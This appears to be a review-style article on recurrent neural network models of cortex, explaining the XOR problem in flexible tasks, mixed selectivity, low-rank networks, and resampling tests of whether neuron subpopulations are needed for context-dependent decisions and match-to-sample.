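# Task-specific and unstructured codes in recurrent neural networks: how flexible input-output mappings shape what is learned

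## Recurrent networks, fixed and flexible mappings, and what counts as structure

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple model neurons connected in loops, so its activity at one moment helps determine its activity at the next. The loops give the network a memory of recent events. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. They train a network on a task that monkeys, rats or mice have learned in the laboratory, then examine its every neuron and connection, which they cannot do in an animal. In some trained networks, groups of neurons correspond to the variables and rules of the task. In others, each neuron responds to a seemingly random mixture of those variables, no groups appear, and the network performs just as well. Researchers disagree about why some networks develop groups and others do not.

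### The rate equation and how training works

Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, write the usual model as three equations. Each of $N$ neurons has an input current $x_i$ and a firing rate $r_i$, and

$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + W^{rec} r + W^{in} u + \text{noise}, \qquad r = [x]_+, \qquad z = W^{out} r.$$

The vector $u$ holds the inputs that the experimenter supplies, such as the strength of a visual signal, and $z$ holds the outputs. The matrix $W^{in}$ carries the inputs to the neurons, and the $N \times N$ matrix $W^{rec}$ connects the neurons to one another. $W^{out}$ is a linear readout, so each output is a weighted sum of the firing rates. The activation function $[x]_+$, which equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, turns currents into rates.

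The term $-x$ is a leak. With no input and no recurrent weights, a neuron's current shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in every interval of length $\tau$. A typical value is 100 milliseconds, which *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* uses in networks of 256 neurons, and at that rate about one part in 22,000 survives a full second. A network that must remember a stimulus for a second therefore depends on its recurrent weights, through which active neurons keep driving one another and offset the leak. On a computer, time moves in steps of length $\Delta t$, and with $\alpha = \Delta t/\tau$ the first equation becomes

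$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \alpha\,(W^{rec} r_{t-1} + W^{in} u_t) + \text{noise}.$$

Steps of 20 milliseconds give $\alpha = 0.2$, so each step keeps 80 percent of the old current.

A neuron's gain is the slope of its activation function at its current input. For $[x]_+$, the gain is 1 above threshold and 0 below it. Song and colleagues point out that the network therefore behaves at any instant like a linear network containing only the active neurons. An input that pushes some neurons above threshold and others below it replaces one linear network with another. Without this switching, the network could compute only weighted sums of its present and past inputs.

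Training begins from random weights. On each trial, the experimenter compares the network's output with a target and squares the difference to get an error. An algorithm then works backwards through the time steps to find how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. This process, called gradient descent, repeats over many thousands of trials. The target constrains only the output, or, as Song and colleagues put it, the *what* but not the *how*. A network of 256 neurons has 65,536 recurrent weights, which allows a great many solutions. In reservoir computing, which *The geometry of cognition* (2026) reviews, the recurrent weights stay fixed or nearly so, and learning happens mostly in the readout. Such networks can still do useful work, which suggests that an internal code need not be shaped by the task.

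### Five tasks as mappings

*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) treats a task as a mapping from every point in an abstract space to a response. Each point is a combination of values of the few task variables that the experimenter controls. Five laboratory tasks recur in the literature on trained networks.

In the *perceptual decision task*, the network receives a single noisy signal and must report the sign of its average. The classic stimulus is a cloud of dots in which some drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random. The signal at any one instant is unreliable, so the network has to add up evidence over time.

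In the *two-sense decision task*, vision and hearing provide consistent evidence. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* models a version in which rats saw flashes, heard clicks or got both, and judged whether the events came faster or slower than 12.5 per second. An ideal observer adds the two signals, and if vision and hearing are equally noisy, the combined estimate has half the variance of either alone. The trained network came close to this ideal, as the rats had.

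The *comparison of two remembered frequencies* presents one vibration, then a delay, then another, and asks which was higher.

In the *context-dependent decision task*, two features appear together and a cue selects the one to judge. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to report either the prevailing motion or the prevailing colour of moving, coloured dots. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated which to report. They then trained a network on an analogous task, with one input for motion evidence, one for colour evidence, two for context, and a target of +1 or −1 at the end of the stimulus.

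In a *delayed match-to-sample task*, a subject sees two stimuli one after the other and reports whether they are the same. Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, adapted this task for mice running through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls of the stem were black or white at first. After a delay of about 1.2 seconds, the mouse saw black walls on the left and white on the right, or the reverse, and earned a reward by turning towards the colour it had seen earlier. After two to four months of training, the mice chose correctly on about 90 percent of trials.

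Kira and colleagues contrast their maze with the more common design in which cue A always means left and cue B always means right. That design is a fixed mapping, in which a given stimulus always calls for the same response. In a flexible mapping, the same stimulus calls for different responses depending on a cue or an earlier stimulus. By this definition the frequency comparison task also looks flexible, because a second vibration of 20 hertz is the higher one after 14 hertz and the lower one after 30. To count it as fixed, the definition has to include any task whose response follows from a simple weighted sum of the inputs, which here is the second frequency minus the first.

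### Where a weighted sum fails

Let the stimulus $s$ and the context $k$ each be +1 or −1, and let the correct answer be their product $s \times k$. The answer equals the stimulus in context +1 and the negative of the stimulus in context −1. A readout that worked directly on $s$ and $k$ would need weights $a$ and $b$ and a constant $c$ such that $as + bk + c$ is positive when the answer is +1 and negative when it is −1. This sets one requirement for each of the four combinations of $s$ and $k$.

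| Stimulus $s$ | Context $k$ | Correct answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | $a + b + c > 0$ |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | $-a - b + c > 0$ |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | $a - b + c < 0$ |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | $-a + b + c < 0$ |

Adding the first two inequalities gives $2c > 0$, and adding the last two gives $2c < 0$, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. For example, with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$ the four sums are 2, −2, 0 and 0, and the second should be positive. Raising $c$ to 3 fixes the second sum but makes the last two 3, when they should be negative. Computer scientists call this the exclusive-or problem, or XOR. *Inter-synaptic learning of combination rules in a cortical network model* notes that many contextual rules have the same form. Each context goes equally often with either response, and so does each stimulus, so only the combination is informative.

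The context-dependent decision task contains this problem. When the two features disagree, with motion pointing to $s$ and colour to $-s$, the correct answer is $s$ in the motion context and $-s$ in the colour context, which is again $s \times k$. The cue is unnecessary on trials where the features agree.

Delayed match-to-sample has the same form, although the network gets no context cue. If the two possible stimuli are coded as +1 and −1, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the ones shown first and second, they match exactly when $s_1 \times s_2 = +1$. The table then applies with $s_1$ in place of the stimulus and $s_2$ in place of the context. The frequency comparison does not have this form, because the sign of $f_1 - f_2$, a weighted sum with weights +1 and −1 and no constant, is right for every pair of frequencies. *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*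 (Valente, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2019) describes both tasks as a stage of working memory followed by a comparison, but a weighted sum of the two stimuli can solve only the frequency comparison.

This depends on how the network receives its inputs. If the experimenter gave it a separate input line for each of the four combinations of $s$ and $k$, the task would be a fixed mapping with four stimuli.

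Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, show that adding a single neuron resolves the contradiction if that neuron responds nonlinearly to the combination of $s$ and $k$. For example, suppose the neuron's rate is $n = [s + k - 1]_+$, which equals 1 when $s$ and $k$ are both +1 and 0 otherwise. Then $4n - s - k - 1$ equals +1, +1, −1 and −1 down the four rows of the table, as required. Such a neuron has mixed selectivity, meaning that its response to a combination of task variables does not follow from its responses to each variable alone.

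By the XOR argument, a network that solves a flexible task must contain some neurons that mix variables nonlinearly, but the mixing need not be orderly. A large population with random input weights contains many different mixtures, and as Ostojic and Fusi explain, training the readout alone can then produce a wide variety of responses. The XOR argument is therefore compatible with both an unstructured code and a task-specific one.

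### The activity matrix and what counts as structure

To determine which of the two a network has, Ostojic and Fusi arrange its activity in a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per condition. The matrix is small enough to write out for the example above, which has one neuron that follows the stimulus, one that follows the context and the mixed neuron, with negative rates allowed for simplicity.

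| | $s$=+1, $k$=+1 | $s$=+1, $k$=−1 | $s$=−1, $k$=+1 | $s$=−1, $k$=−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus neuron | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Context neuron | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mixed neuron | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real experiments have more columns. The monkeys' task described in *A dendritic disinhibitory circuit mechanism for pathway-specific gating* combines six strengths of motion with six of colour, giving 36 stimuli, and each appears in two contexts, which makes 72 columns.

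Each column is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the arrangement of these points is the geometry of the population code. In the first two rows the four columns are the corners of a square. A linear readout of a square can produce 14 of the 16 ways to sort four conditions into two classes, all except XOR and its mirror image. The third row lifts one corner out of the plane, so the points become the corners of a tetrahedron and all 16 are possible. The dimensionality of the code, the number of independent directions that the activity occupies, rises from two to three. Fusi and colleagues work out how far pure selectivity limits this number. For two variables with $k$ values each (here $k$ is a number, not the context), neurons that each respond to only one variable give at most $2k - 1$ dimensions, counting the offset from the origin as one, whereas nonlinear mixing allows $k^2$.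 With six motion strengths and six colour strengths, that is 11 against 36. The drawback of high dimensionality is that a code that keeps every combination far apart from the others gives a readout little basis for handling combinations it was not trained on.

Each row is the response profile of a single neuron. Ostojic and Fusi plot each neuron as a point whose coordinates are the strengths of its responses to each variable, and ask whether the points form clusters. Clusters indicate subpopulations, which are groups of neurons that share a pattern of responses, while a single shapeless cloud indicates an unstructured code.

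The same geometry can arise from different groupings of neurons. If we replace the stimulus neuron and the context neuron with two others, one responding to $(s+k)/\sqrt{2}$ and one to $(s-k)/\sqrt{2}$, the four columns still form a square of the same size, rotated by 45 degrees. A readout can do everything it could before, but no neuron now responds to the stimulus alone. Grouping describes which neurons do what, while geometry describes directions of activity, and a set of these directions, a subspace, may involve every neuron. The two still constrain each other. Neurons with identical profiles contribute identical rows, so a population that falls into five groups of exact copies has at most five dimensions, however many neurons it contains. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* develops this link between clustering and maximum dimensionality for recordings from cortex.

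Connections can have structure of their own, and it need not show in the activity. Take 200 neurons, each with random weights $p_i$ and $q_i$ from two inputs A and B. Let the cue silence the second hundred neurons in context A and the first hundred in context B, and set the readout weight to $p_i$ in the first hundred and $q_i$ in the second. In context A, as long as the active neurons stay above threshold, the output is, apart from a constant,

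$$A \sum p_i^2 + B \sum p_i q_i.$$

If the weights have mean 0 and variance 1, the first sum is near 100, while the products in the second largely cancel, leaving a sum of the order of 10. Input A therefore reaches the output and B mostly does not; in context B, the reverse happens. While active, both groups of 100 neurons have the same distribution of responses to A and B. The groups differ in how the cue affects them and in how their input weights match their readout weights. Ostojic and Fusi describe trained networks of this kind. To find such groups, they represent each neuron by a row of its incoming and outgoing weights and apply the same cluster analysis to those rows.

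In a recurrent network of 256 neurons, that row would hold 512 recurrent weights. Low-rank networks make the analysis manageable because their recurrent matrix is a sum of a few products of two vectors, $m n^T$. Each product combines the network's activity into a single number using the weights $n$, then feeds that number back to the neurons through the weights $m$. With one product, two stimulus inputs, two context inputs and one output, seven numbers completely describe each neuron's connections. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) defines a population as a cluster in this space of connection patterns, and treats the number of populations as separate from the number of products.

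### Two candidate explanations

*Linking task structure and neural network dynamics*, by Márton, Zhou and Rajan, compares two animal studies. One found only mixed neurons, without groups, in parietal cortex during a multisensory decision, while the other found groups of neurons with distinct profiles in rat prefrontal cortex during odour discrimination. Márton, Zhou and Rajan conclude that the choice of task could largely account for the difference, because in an experiment with networks only the context-dependent and match-to-sample tasks produced groups. *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory* describes a smaller comparison, in which researchers trained 20 networks to sort stimuli by a fixed rule and compared them with networks of the same output structure that had to switch rules. The category was easier to decode, independently of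 the particular stimulus, in the fixed-rule networks.

The rival explanation is that structure depends on factors present before the task or apart from it, such as the size of the starting weights, the activation function and the form of the inputs. Networks that learn the same task can differ. Wierda, Dora and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, gave each network its own random starting weights and found wide variation in accuracy, bias and decision speed on a two-sense task. The networks in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* solved delayed decisions about equally well whether their activity oscillated or ramped and decayed. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) tested networks without recurrence on a same-different judgement, a task of the XOR form. It reports that the weights became organised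 when training reshaped the networks' internal code, but showed no discernible structure when training left that code near its random start. The second kind of network still learned the task, which suggests that a flexible mapping is not enough to force visible structure.

Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, accept that the strength of the initial connections matters, and take the results on flexible tasks as evidence that the demands of the task matter as well. Ostojic and Fusi, by contrast, hold that the computation in the context-dependent task requires groups in the connections, while the details of learning determine whether groups also appear in the activity. On that view, a network whose activity looks unstructured may be as task-specific as any other in its connections, which recordings of activity do not show.

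## Five laboratory tasks and a test of whether groups of neurons are needed

Ostojic's view that flexible tasks need groups in the connections comes largely from experiments in his own laboratory. In *Complementary roles of dimensionality and population structure in neural computations*, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2020) trained 100 networks of 512 neurons on each of the five tasks, each network starting from its own random weights. A journal published a revised, more cautiously worded version in 2022.

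The researchers looked for groups among the neurons of the trained networks. But a network that has groups might work just as well without them. To test whether the groups were needed, the researchers trained much simpler networks on the same tasks, then scrambled their connections in a way that removed the groups while keeping as much else as possible. They then checked whether the networks could still do the tasks.

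### Looking for groups

To describe a neuron by its responses, the researchers approximated its firing rate with a weighted sum of the task variables. With a stimulus $s$, a choice $c$ and a context $k$, for instance, the rate of neuron $i$ is

$$r_i \approx \beta_i^{s}\, s + \beta_i^{c}\, c + \beta_i^{k}\, k + \text{constant}.$$

The coefficients $\beta$ are the neuron's coordinates, so a network becomes a cloud of 512 points. The number of coefficients ranged from two to four depending on the task, according to Ladd's notes on the study in *Review 34*.

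A statistical test named ePAIRS then compares this cloud with random ones. Two neurons whose points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin respond to the variables in nearly the same proportions, so the test measures the angle between each neuron and its nearest neighbours. It does the same for artificial clouds that have the same overall shape as the real one but are drawn from a single Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. If the neurons form groups, the angles are smaller in the real cloud than in the artificial ones. If the neurons are spread more evenly than chance would produce, the angles are larger.

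With 512 neurons, two coefficients and a perfectly round cloud, each neuron's nearest neighbour is on average 360/(2 × 512) ≈ 0.35 degrees away. If the neurons occupied only a quarter of all directions, the average would be about 0.09 degrees.

The researchers applied the test to the responses of ordinary networks, in which training can change every recurrent weight, and to the connections of low-rank networks, with 100 networks per task in each case. They found clouds that looked like a single Gaussian on the perceptual, two-sense and frequency tasks, but not on the context-dependent and match-to-sample tasks. Ladd reports the same split for responses and for connections.

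The test uses only angles, so it ignores how far a neuron lies from the origin. It would count a network as unstructured even if half the neurons responded strongly and half weakly, as long as both halves responded to the same range of mixtures. A positive result also does not necessarily mean that the neurons form clusters, because many other shapes differ from a Gaussian.

### Networks with one or two internal variables

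Dubreuil and colleagues next turned to low-rank networks, whose recurrent matrix is a sum of $R$ products $m n^T$, where $R$ is the rank. For each task they trained ten networks at every rank from 1 to 5, or 250 networks across the five tasks, and took the lowest rank that gave good performance as the minimal rank.

Rank one is simple enough to work through by hand, as Valente (2019), in *Reverse-engineering low-rank recurrent neural networks*, his master's thesis, does. Apart from what the inputs drive directly, the activity of all $N$ neurons follows a single number $\kappa$, with neuron $i$ receiving the current $\kappa m_i$. Without input, this number obeys

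$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\, \phi(\kappa m_i).$$

The activation function $\phi$ here is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. Close to zero it is nearly a straight line with slope 1, and the equation reduces to

$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = (\omega - 1)\,\kappa, \qquad \omega = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i m_i.$$

The overlap $\omega$ measures how well the two vectors match. When $\omega$ is below 1, $\kappa$ decays to zero and the network forgets. When $\omega$ is above 1, $\kappa$ grows away from zero until the activation function levels off, and it settles at either a positive or a negative value.

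On the perceptual decision task, Valente's trained rank-one networks had overlaps between 1.1 and 1.5. With $\tau$ at 100 milliseconds, an overlap of 1.1 makes $\kappa$ grow by a factor of 2.7 every second, which is slow enough for noisy evidence to push $\kappa$ back and forth before the network settles on an answer. One internal variable is enough for this task, but the input has to act along $n$ or $m$ for the network to accumulate it, and the readout has to follow $m$.

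Comparing two frequencies takes two variables, and Valente and colleagues show on a 2020 poster that one is persistent and the other transient. The persistent variable holds the first frequency, $f_1$, through the delay and then adds the second, $f_2$, which gives $f_1 + f_2$. The transient variable responds to $f_1$ but fades during the delay, so after the second stimulus it holds only $f_2$. Subtracting twice the transient variable from the persistent one leaves $f_1 - f_2$. For 14 hertz followed by 30, the variables are 44 and 30, and the result is 44 − 60 = −16, which is negative because the second frequency was higher.

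Match-to-sample also takes two variables, but the network uses them differently. In Valente's most common solution, the network has two stable states while it waits, top and bottom. If the first stimulus is A, the activity goes to the bottom state, and if it is B, to the top. A second stimulus A leaves the activity where it is. A second stimulus B temporarily replaces the two stable states with a cycle, which carries the activity round to the opposite state. The four kinds of trial then end as follows.

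| First stimulus | State during the delay | Second stimulus | Final state | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bottom | A | Bottom | Match |
| A | Bottom | B | Top | No match |
| B | Top | A | Top | No match |
| B | Top | B | Bottom | Match |

The second stimulus thus changes how the network's activity evolves, which a weighted sum of two remembered stimuli could not do. This mechanism relies on each stimulus lasting a fixed 500 milliseconds, although the delay between them could vary from half a second to five seconds. Training also produced, less often, a solution with four stable states, two for remembering the first stimulus and two for the answer.

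The context-dependent decision task needs only rank one, because a single variable can accumulate whichever evidence is relevant. A flexible mapping like this one can therefore need fewer internal variables than a fixed mapping such as the frequency comparison, which needs two.

These minimal ranks are the lowest at which training by gradient descent succeeded. Valente infers that match-to-sample needs rank two because his rank-one networks never converged to a satisfactory solution, and he calls this minimum a hypothesis. Minimal-rank networks may also exclude solutions that higher-rank networks use. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* shows that rank-one networks allow only one of two proposed ways of selecting the relevant input. Other tasks may need connections of much higher rank.

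### The resampling test

Seven numbers describe each neuron's connections in a rank-one network for the context-dependent task. A rank-two network for match-to-sample also has seven per neuron, because it has one more pair of vectors $m$ and $n$ but two fewer inputs.

The researchers plot each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its seven connection parameters and fit a single Gaussian to the points. A seven-dimensional Gaussian has 7 means and 28 variances and covariances, so 35 numbers replace the 3,584 connection parameters of a 512-neuron network. They then draw new neurons from the Gaussian, build a network from them, and measure its accuracy. The new network keeps the original's average weights and correlations, such as the correlation between a neuron's input weight and its output weight, but loses all other structure, including any groups.

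Valente's thesis contains an early version of the test. For the perceptual task, he used six parameters to set the correlations between Gaussian vectors and trained only those six. He then sampled the vectors 20 times to produce 20 networks of 500 neurons, all of which performed the task. The networks he had trained in the ordinary way behaved a little differently. He attributes the difference to several populations that gave them finer control, so groups can arise even on a task that does not need them.

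In the full study, resampling the weights from one Gaussian preserved performance on the perceptual, two-sense and frequency tasks but ruined it on the context-dependent and match-to-sample tasks. The researchers then fitted a mixture of two Gaussians, in which each neuron belongs to one of two groups with its own means and covariances. Drawing new weights from this mixture restored performance on both tasks, but for match-to-sample the researchers first had to retrain the fitted distribution, so the evidence there is less direct.

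A hand-built example in the thesis shows what is lost by fitting a single Gaussian to all the neurons. The vectors $m_1$ and $n_2$ have an overlap of +1 in one population of neurons and −1 in a second population of equal size, so their overlap across the whole network is zero. A strong input drives the first population to the flat part of its activation function, where it hardly responds to further changes, and the −1 of the second population then dominates. This changes the interaction between the network's two internal variables, and the network goes from having two stable states to cycling. A single Gaussian has only the overall overlap of zero, so it loses the opposing interactions that make this change possible. Márton and colleagues make the general point that inputs modulate all of the dynamics in unison in an undifferentiated network, whereas separate groups allow an input to change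 one part and leave another alone.

Valente and colleagues list the results for each task on their 2020 poster. The task descriptions come mostly from their 2019 version.

| Task | What the network has to do | Minimal rank | Minimal number of subpopulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual decision | Accumulate one signal | 1 | 1 |
| Two-sense decision | Accumulate two signals together | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison of two frequencies | Remember a quantity, then compare | 2 | 1 |
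| Context-dependent decision | Accumulate the signal that the cue selects | 1 | 2 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | Remember an item, then compare | 2 | 2 |
| Delayed non-match-to-sample | The same, with the answers reversed | 2 | 2 |
| Context-dependent decision with $n$ contexts | Accumulate one of $n$ signals | 1 | $n$ |

The 2022 version gives the same number of subpopulations for each of the five main tasks, and the same ranks for the two flexible ones. The boldest claim is in the last row, where the number of groups grows with the number of rules. With ten contexts, a network of 512 neurons would have about 51 per group. The 2019 poster includes accuracy for versions with three, five and ten signals.

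### Extra dimensions and strong starting weights

Extra dimensions might be able to replace groups of neurons. Random mixing solves the XOR problem by spreading activity over more dimensions, which a rank-one network can do very little. Dubreuil and colleagues therefore trained networks of higher rank on the context-dependent task, fitted one or two Gaussians, and this time retrained the fitted distributions to maximize performance. The single-population networks still fell short of good accuracy. This control covers only one task, and for each combination of rank and number of populations, the researchers drew ten resampled networks from a single distribution. The results therefore show how much performance varies with sampling, but not how much it varies between trained networks.

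The other worry is that low-rank networks are artificial, because training usually starts from a full random matrix $J_0$ and adds changes to it. For networks trained this way, the team computed the learned part of the connections, $\Delta J = J - J_0$, where $J$ is the matrix after training. They kept only the strongest few components of $\Delta J$, added them back to $J_0$ and checked that the network still worked. They then fitted a Gaussian to the connection profiles in the reduced $\Delta J$ and resampled it as before.

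Keeping only a few components of the learned part of the weights usually does not hurt performance. In his summary of the laboratory's work, Valente (2022) describes earlier experiments on three tasks with two strengths of starting weights, in which a matrix of rank five or less could replace the learned part without loss.

Resampled networks came closer to the originals when the starting weights were weak. The researchers used starting weights with a variance of $1/N$, which for 512 neurons means a typical weight of about 0.044, and weaker ones with a variance of $0.1/N$, which means a typical weight of about 0.014. With strong starting weights, the changes made during training are correlated with the initial random matrix. Resampling destroys those correlations along with any groups, so accuracy can drop even on a task that doesn't need groups.

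This limits what the resampling test can show. Its results are clearest in networks with no random matrix or a weak one. A failed resampling is ambiguous when the random starting weights are strong, which is when one would most expect training to leave an unstructured code in place. The test is therefore weakest in the condition that matters most for the rival explanation, that starting weights decide how much structure appears.

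The weak-start analysis also left out 49 of the 100 networks trained on match-to-sample, one of the two tasks that matter, because their accuracy was below 95 percent after training. Excluding networks that have not learned a task is reasonable when studying how networks solve it, but the result then describes only the 51 networks that succeeded under these training settings. The other 49 might have reached a different solution with longer training.

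*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* later used a network trained on a context-dependent task with three possible actions (left, right and none). Training changed only the recurrent and context weights, while the stimulus and output weights stayed random and fixed. Comparing trained with resampled networks again indicated a non-random population structure.

### Statistical populations and types of neuron

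Dubreuil and colleagues wrote in their 2020 abstract that flexible mappings "required networks to be organized into several sub-populations". In the 2022 version, they make the weaker claim that flexible mappings require a non-random population structure, and that several subpopulations are one way to describe it. Márton and colleagues, commenting on the 2022 version, take the drop in accuracy after resampling as confirmation that population structure is necessary, and refer to groupings with different response profiles. The resampling test supports the more careful 2022 wording, as a small example shows.

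Take 512 neurons that each receive a stimulus $s$ and a context $k$, both +1 or −1, through random weights $p$ and $q$ with mean 0 and variance 1. Let each neuron's rate be $[ps + qk]_+$ and its output weight be $w = pq$. The network's output is

$$\sum_i p_i q_i\,[p_i s + q_i k]_+.$$

This is about +144 when $s$ and $k$ agree and about −144 when they differ, varying by about 39 with the weights drawn. The network solves the XOR problem but contains no groups, because $p$ and $q$ come from one round cloud and $w$ varies smoothly with both.

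The resampling test gives the same result as for the flexible tasks, even though the original network has no separate populations. The covariances between $p$, $q$ and $w$ are all zero, so a single Gaussian fitted to the three makes the output weights independent of the input weights, and the resampled network performs at chance. However, $p$ and $q$ tend to have the same sign where $w$ is positive and opposite signs where it is negative. Fitting one Gaussian to each of these two groups of neurons captures this relationship. New weights drawn from the two Gaussians give an output of about +62 or −62, give or take about 22, which is almost always right.

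The failure of one Gaussian therefore shows that the task depends on some relation among the weights that averages and pairwise correlations do not capture. Distinct groups are one such relation, and a smooth dependence like $w = pq$ is another. This fits the earlier point that training only the readout of a randomly connected network can solve a flexible task, since the neurons' responses stay random and the structure is in how the output weights relate to them.

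Even when a network contains two populations, they may be hard to see. In the thesis example with overlaps of +1 and −1, the two clouds have the same centre, and the correlation between the two weights, calculated from the numbers given there, is only about 0.26 in one cloud and −0.26 in the other. Valente remarks that a simple scatter plot may not reveal them. He separated them by checking which neurons a strong input pushed to the flat part of the activation function, then fitted a line to each set. A biologist would probably not classify them as two cell types.

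The "2" in the table is the minimum number of populations, and training can produce more. With different training settings, Dubreuil and colleagues obtained a network for the context-dependent task that used three populations, plus a fourth whose neurons took no part. Each of the three controlled one of the couplings that steer the network's internal variable.

In the 2020 poster, Valente and colleagues compare two ways of training on the context-dependent task and confirm that groups in the connections do not always show up in the responses. They propose detecting such groups by silencing chosen neurons. Removing a set of neurons that has a particular role in the connections should cause a particular kind of error, whatever their responses look like.

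The reverse happened in a control on the two-sense task. Dubreuil and colleagues gave the network context cues that were irrelevant to the task and made the cue weights five times stronger. The cues pushed some neurons towards the flat part of their activation function. These neurons then showed nonlinear mixed selectivity, and their responses to the stimuli changed with context, much as one would expect in a network that switches between rules. But silencing the neurons most selective for context reduced performance about as much as silencing randomly chosen neurons.

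## How a context cue changes which input a network integrates

In the two-sense network with strengthened cues, context changed the neurons' gains but not which evidence the network used. On the context-dependent decision task, by contrast, a change in gain selects the evidence. A rank-one network shows how, because a single equation describes the combined activity of all its neurons.

### From many neurons to one variable

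Let the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ be $m_i n_j / N$. Two streams of evidence, $u_A$ and $u_B$, reach neuron $i$ through the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$. The cue adds a steady current $c_i$, which has one value in context A and another in context B. The total current obeys

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + m_i\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\,\phi(x_j) + a_i u_A + b_i u_B + c_i.$$

The sum over $j$ is the same number for every neuron, so the recurrent connections can only add more or less of one fixed pattern, $m$. The evidence likewise adds only the patterns $a$ and $b$. Any other pattern in the activity leaks away, and once it has gone,

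$$x_i = \kappa\, m_i + v_A\, a_i + v_B\, b_i + c_i,$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two streams of evidence, smoothed over a time of about $\tau$. Substituting this into the first equation and collecting the terms in $m_i$ leaves the earlier equation for the internal variable $\kappa$, except that each $x_j$ now includes the evidence and the cue:

$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\,\phi(x_j).$$

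Ostojic and Fusi treat low-rank recurrent weights as an extra set of output and input weights. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) count one direction of activity for each outer product in the recurrent matrix and one for each input. A rank-one network with two evidence inputs and two context inputs therefore keeps its activity mostly within five directions, however many neurons it has. They also prove that when the inputs vary in two independent ways, here the two strengths of evidence, the activity stays on a surface of at most three dimensions, with time as the third.

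The remaining sum can be simplified further. Suppose that the weights $n$, $m$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ of every neuron come from a single Gaussian distribution in which $n$ averages zero. By a standard result known as Stein's lemma, the average of $n\,\phi(x)$ then equals the covariance of $n$ and $x$ multiplied by the average slope of $\phi$. Since $x$ is a sum of four terms, the covariance splits into four parts:

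$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + g\,(\omega\,\kappa + \sigma_A v_A + \sigma_B v_B + \sigma_c).$$

Here $g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \phi'(x_j)$ is the average gain of the neurons, and $\sigma_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j a_j$ is the overlap of $n$ with the weights of input A. Similarly, $\omega$, $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_c$ are the overlaps of $n$ with $m$, $b$ and $c$.

The effective coupling of input A, $g\,\sigma_A$, sets how fast a given amount of A-evidence moves $\kappa$. The strength of the feedback is $g\,\omega$. When it equals 1, the feedback exactly cancels the leak, and $\kappa$ adds up evidence without loss. A cue that only selects between inputs has $\sigma_c = 0$, because otherwise it would push $\kappa$ towards the same answer on every trial in that context.

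### Why a single population cannot switch inputs

The cue can still change $g$, because a strong current pushes neurons towards the flat ends of the hyperbolic tangent, which lowers their gain. But the same $g$ multiplies the whole bracket. If both overlaps are 1, both couplings fall from 0.8 to 0.1 when the gain does. The network becomes less sensitive to all evidence, but the ratio of the two couplings stays at $\sigma_A/\sigma_B$ in every context.

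Since $g$ is positive, the recurrent input to $\kappa$ has the same sign as a weighted sum of the evidence, the cue and $\kappa$ itself, with fixed weights. No such sum can match the sign of A in one context and the sign of B in the other whenever the two disagree, so this is the XOR problem again.

The argument assumes that $n$ has zero mean and that the weights follow a single Gaussian distribution. If the mean of $n$ is not zero, the equation gains another term, the mean of $n$ times the mean firing rate. This term is not proportional to $g$ and could in principle change the balance between the inputs, although resampling trained weights from a single fitted Gaussian ruined performance. The argument also does not cover smooth but non-Gaussian relations among the weights, like the earlier example in which each output weight was the product of two input weights.

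### Two groups with separate gains

With several groups of neurons, each group has its own overlaps and its own average gain, and the contributions add up. If group $p$ contains a share $\alpha_p$ of the neurons, the coupling of input A is

$$\sum_p \alpha_p\, \sigma_A^{(p)}\, g_p.$$

Dubreuil and colleagues use this formula to explain the context-dependent task. Suppose a network has two groups of neurons of equal size. In group 1, $n$ has an overlap of 2 with the weights of input A and 0 with those of input B, and in group 2 the overlaps are reversed. In context A, the cue leaves group 1 with a gain of 0.8 and lowers the gain of group 2 to 0.1. The coupling is then ½ × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8 for input A and ½ × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1 for input B. In context B the gains swap, and so do the couplings. If the neurons instead formed a single group with the same overall overlaps, 1 for each input, and an average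 gain of 0.45, both couplings would be 0.45 in both contexts.

Suppose input A favours one answer with strength +1 and input B favours the other with strength −1. The two-group network receives a net input of 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7 in context A and 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 in context B. The single-group network receives 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 in both contexts, so it performs at chance.

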